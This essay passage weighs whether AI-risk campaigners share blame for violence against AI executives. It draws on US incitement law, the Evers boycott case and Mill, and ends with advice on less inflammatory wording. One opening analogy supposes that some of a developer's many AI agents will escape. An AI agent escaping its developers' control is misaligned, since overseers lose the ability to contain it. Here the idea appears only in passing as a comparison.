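Some critics say that people like Yudkowsky and Krueger share responsibility for attacks even if they call for nonviolence. If ten million people hear that a few named executives are about to kill their children, and one listener in a million responds with violence, there will be ten attackers. The speaker can't know who they will be, just as a developer who runs ten thousand agents can't know which one will escape. If developers must answer for a foreseeable kind of harm, it seems campaigners must too.

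There is some evidence for the worry even within Stop AI, a group committed to nonviolence. One of its founders disappeared in late 2025 after San Francisco police warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI. Kaufmyn has publicly appealed to him to get in touch.

The charge of incitement is legally very weak. Since 1969 the US Supreme Court has allowed the government to punish a speaker for advocating lawbreaking only if he intends to produce lawless action at once and is likely to succeed. In the Mississippi boycott case, the organiser Charles Evers told a crowd that anyone who broke the boycott would get a broken neck. The Court held that even this was protected, noting that the violence in evidence had come weeks or months later. A published forecast that AI will kill everyone, with a request to call your senator, is much further from incitement.

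The best moral reply to the charge of incitement is that the warnings might be true and people need to hear them. Voters can't demand that lawmakers prevent a danger that nobody describes to them. Founders also make the same warnings. Kaufmyn quoted Altman's remark that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us", which would also be incitement if predicting a catastrophe were enough.

But this reply justifies giving the warning, not every way of wording it. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to say in print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish them for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Campaigners can reduce the danger without giving up much by criticising decisions more than personalities, leaving out home addresses, and reporting threats to the police. They could also choose a better comparison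 than a gun to the head, which is the standard example of a threat so immediate that you may fight back, whereas Krueger's audience had time to vote, sue and organise.
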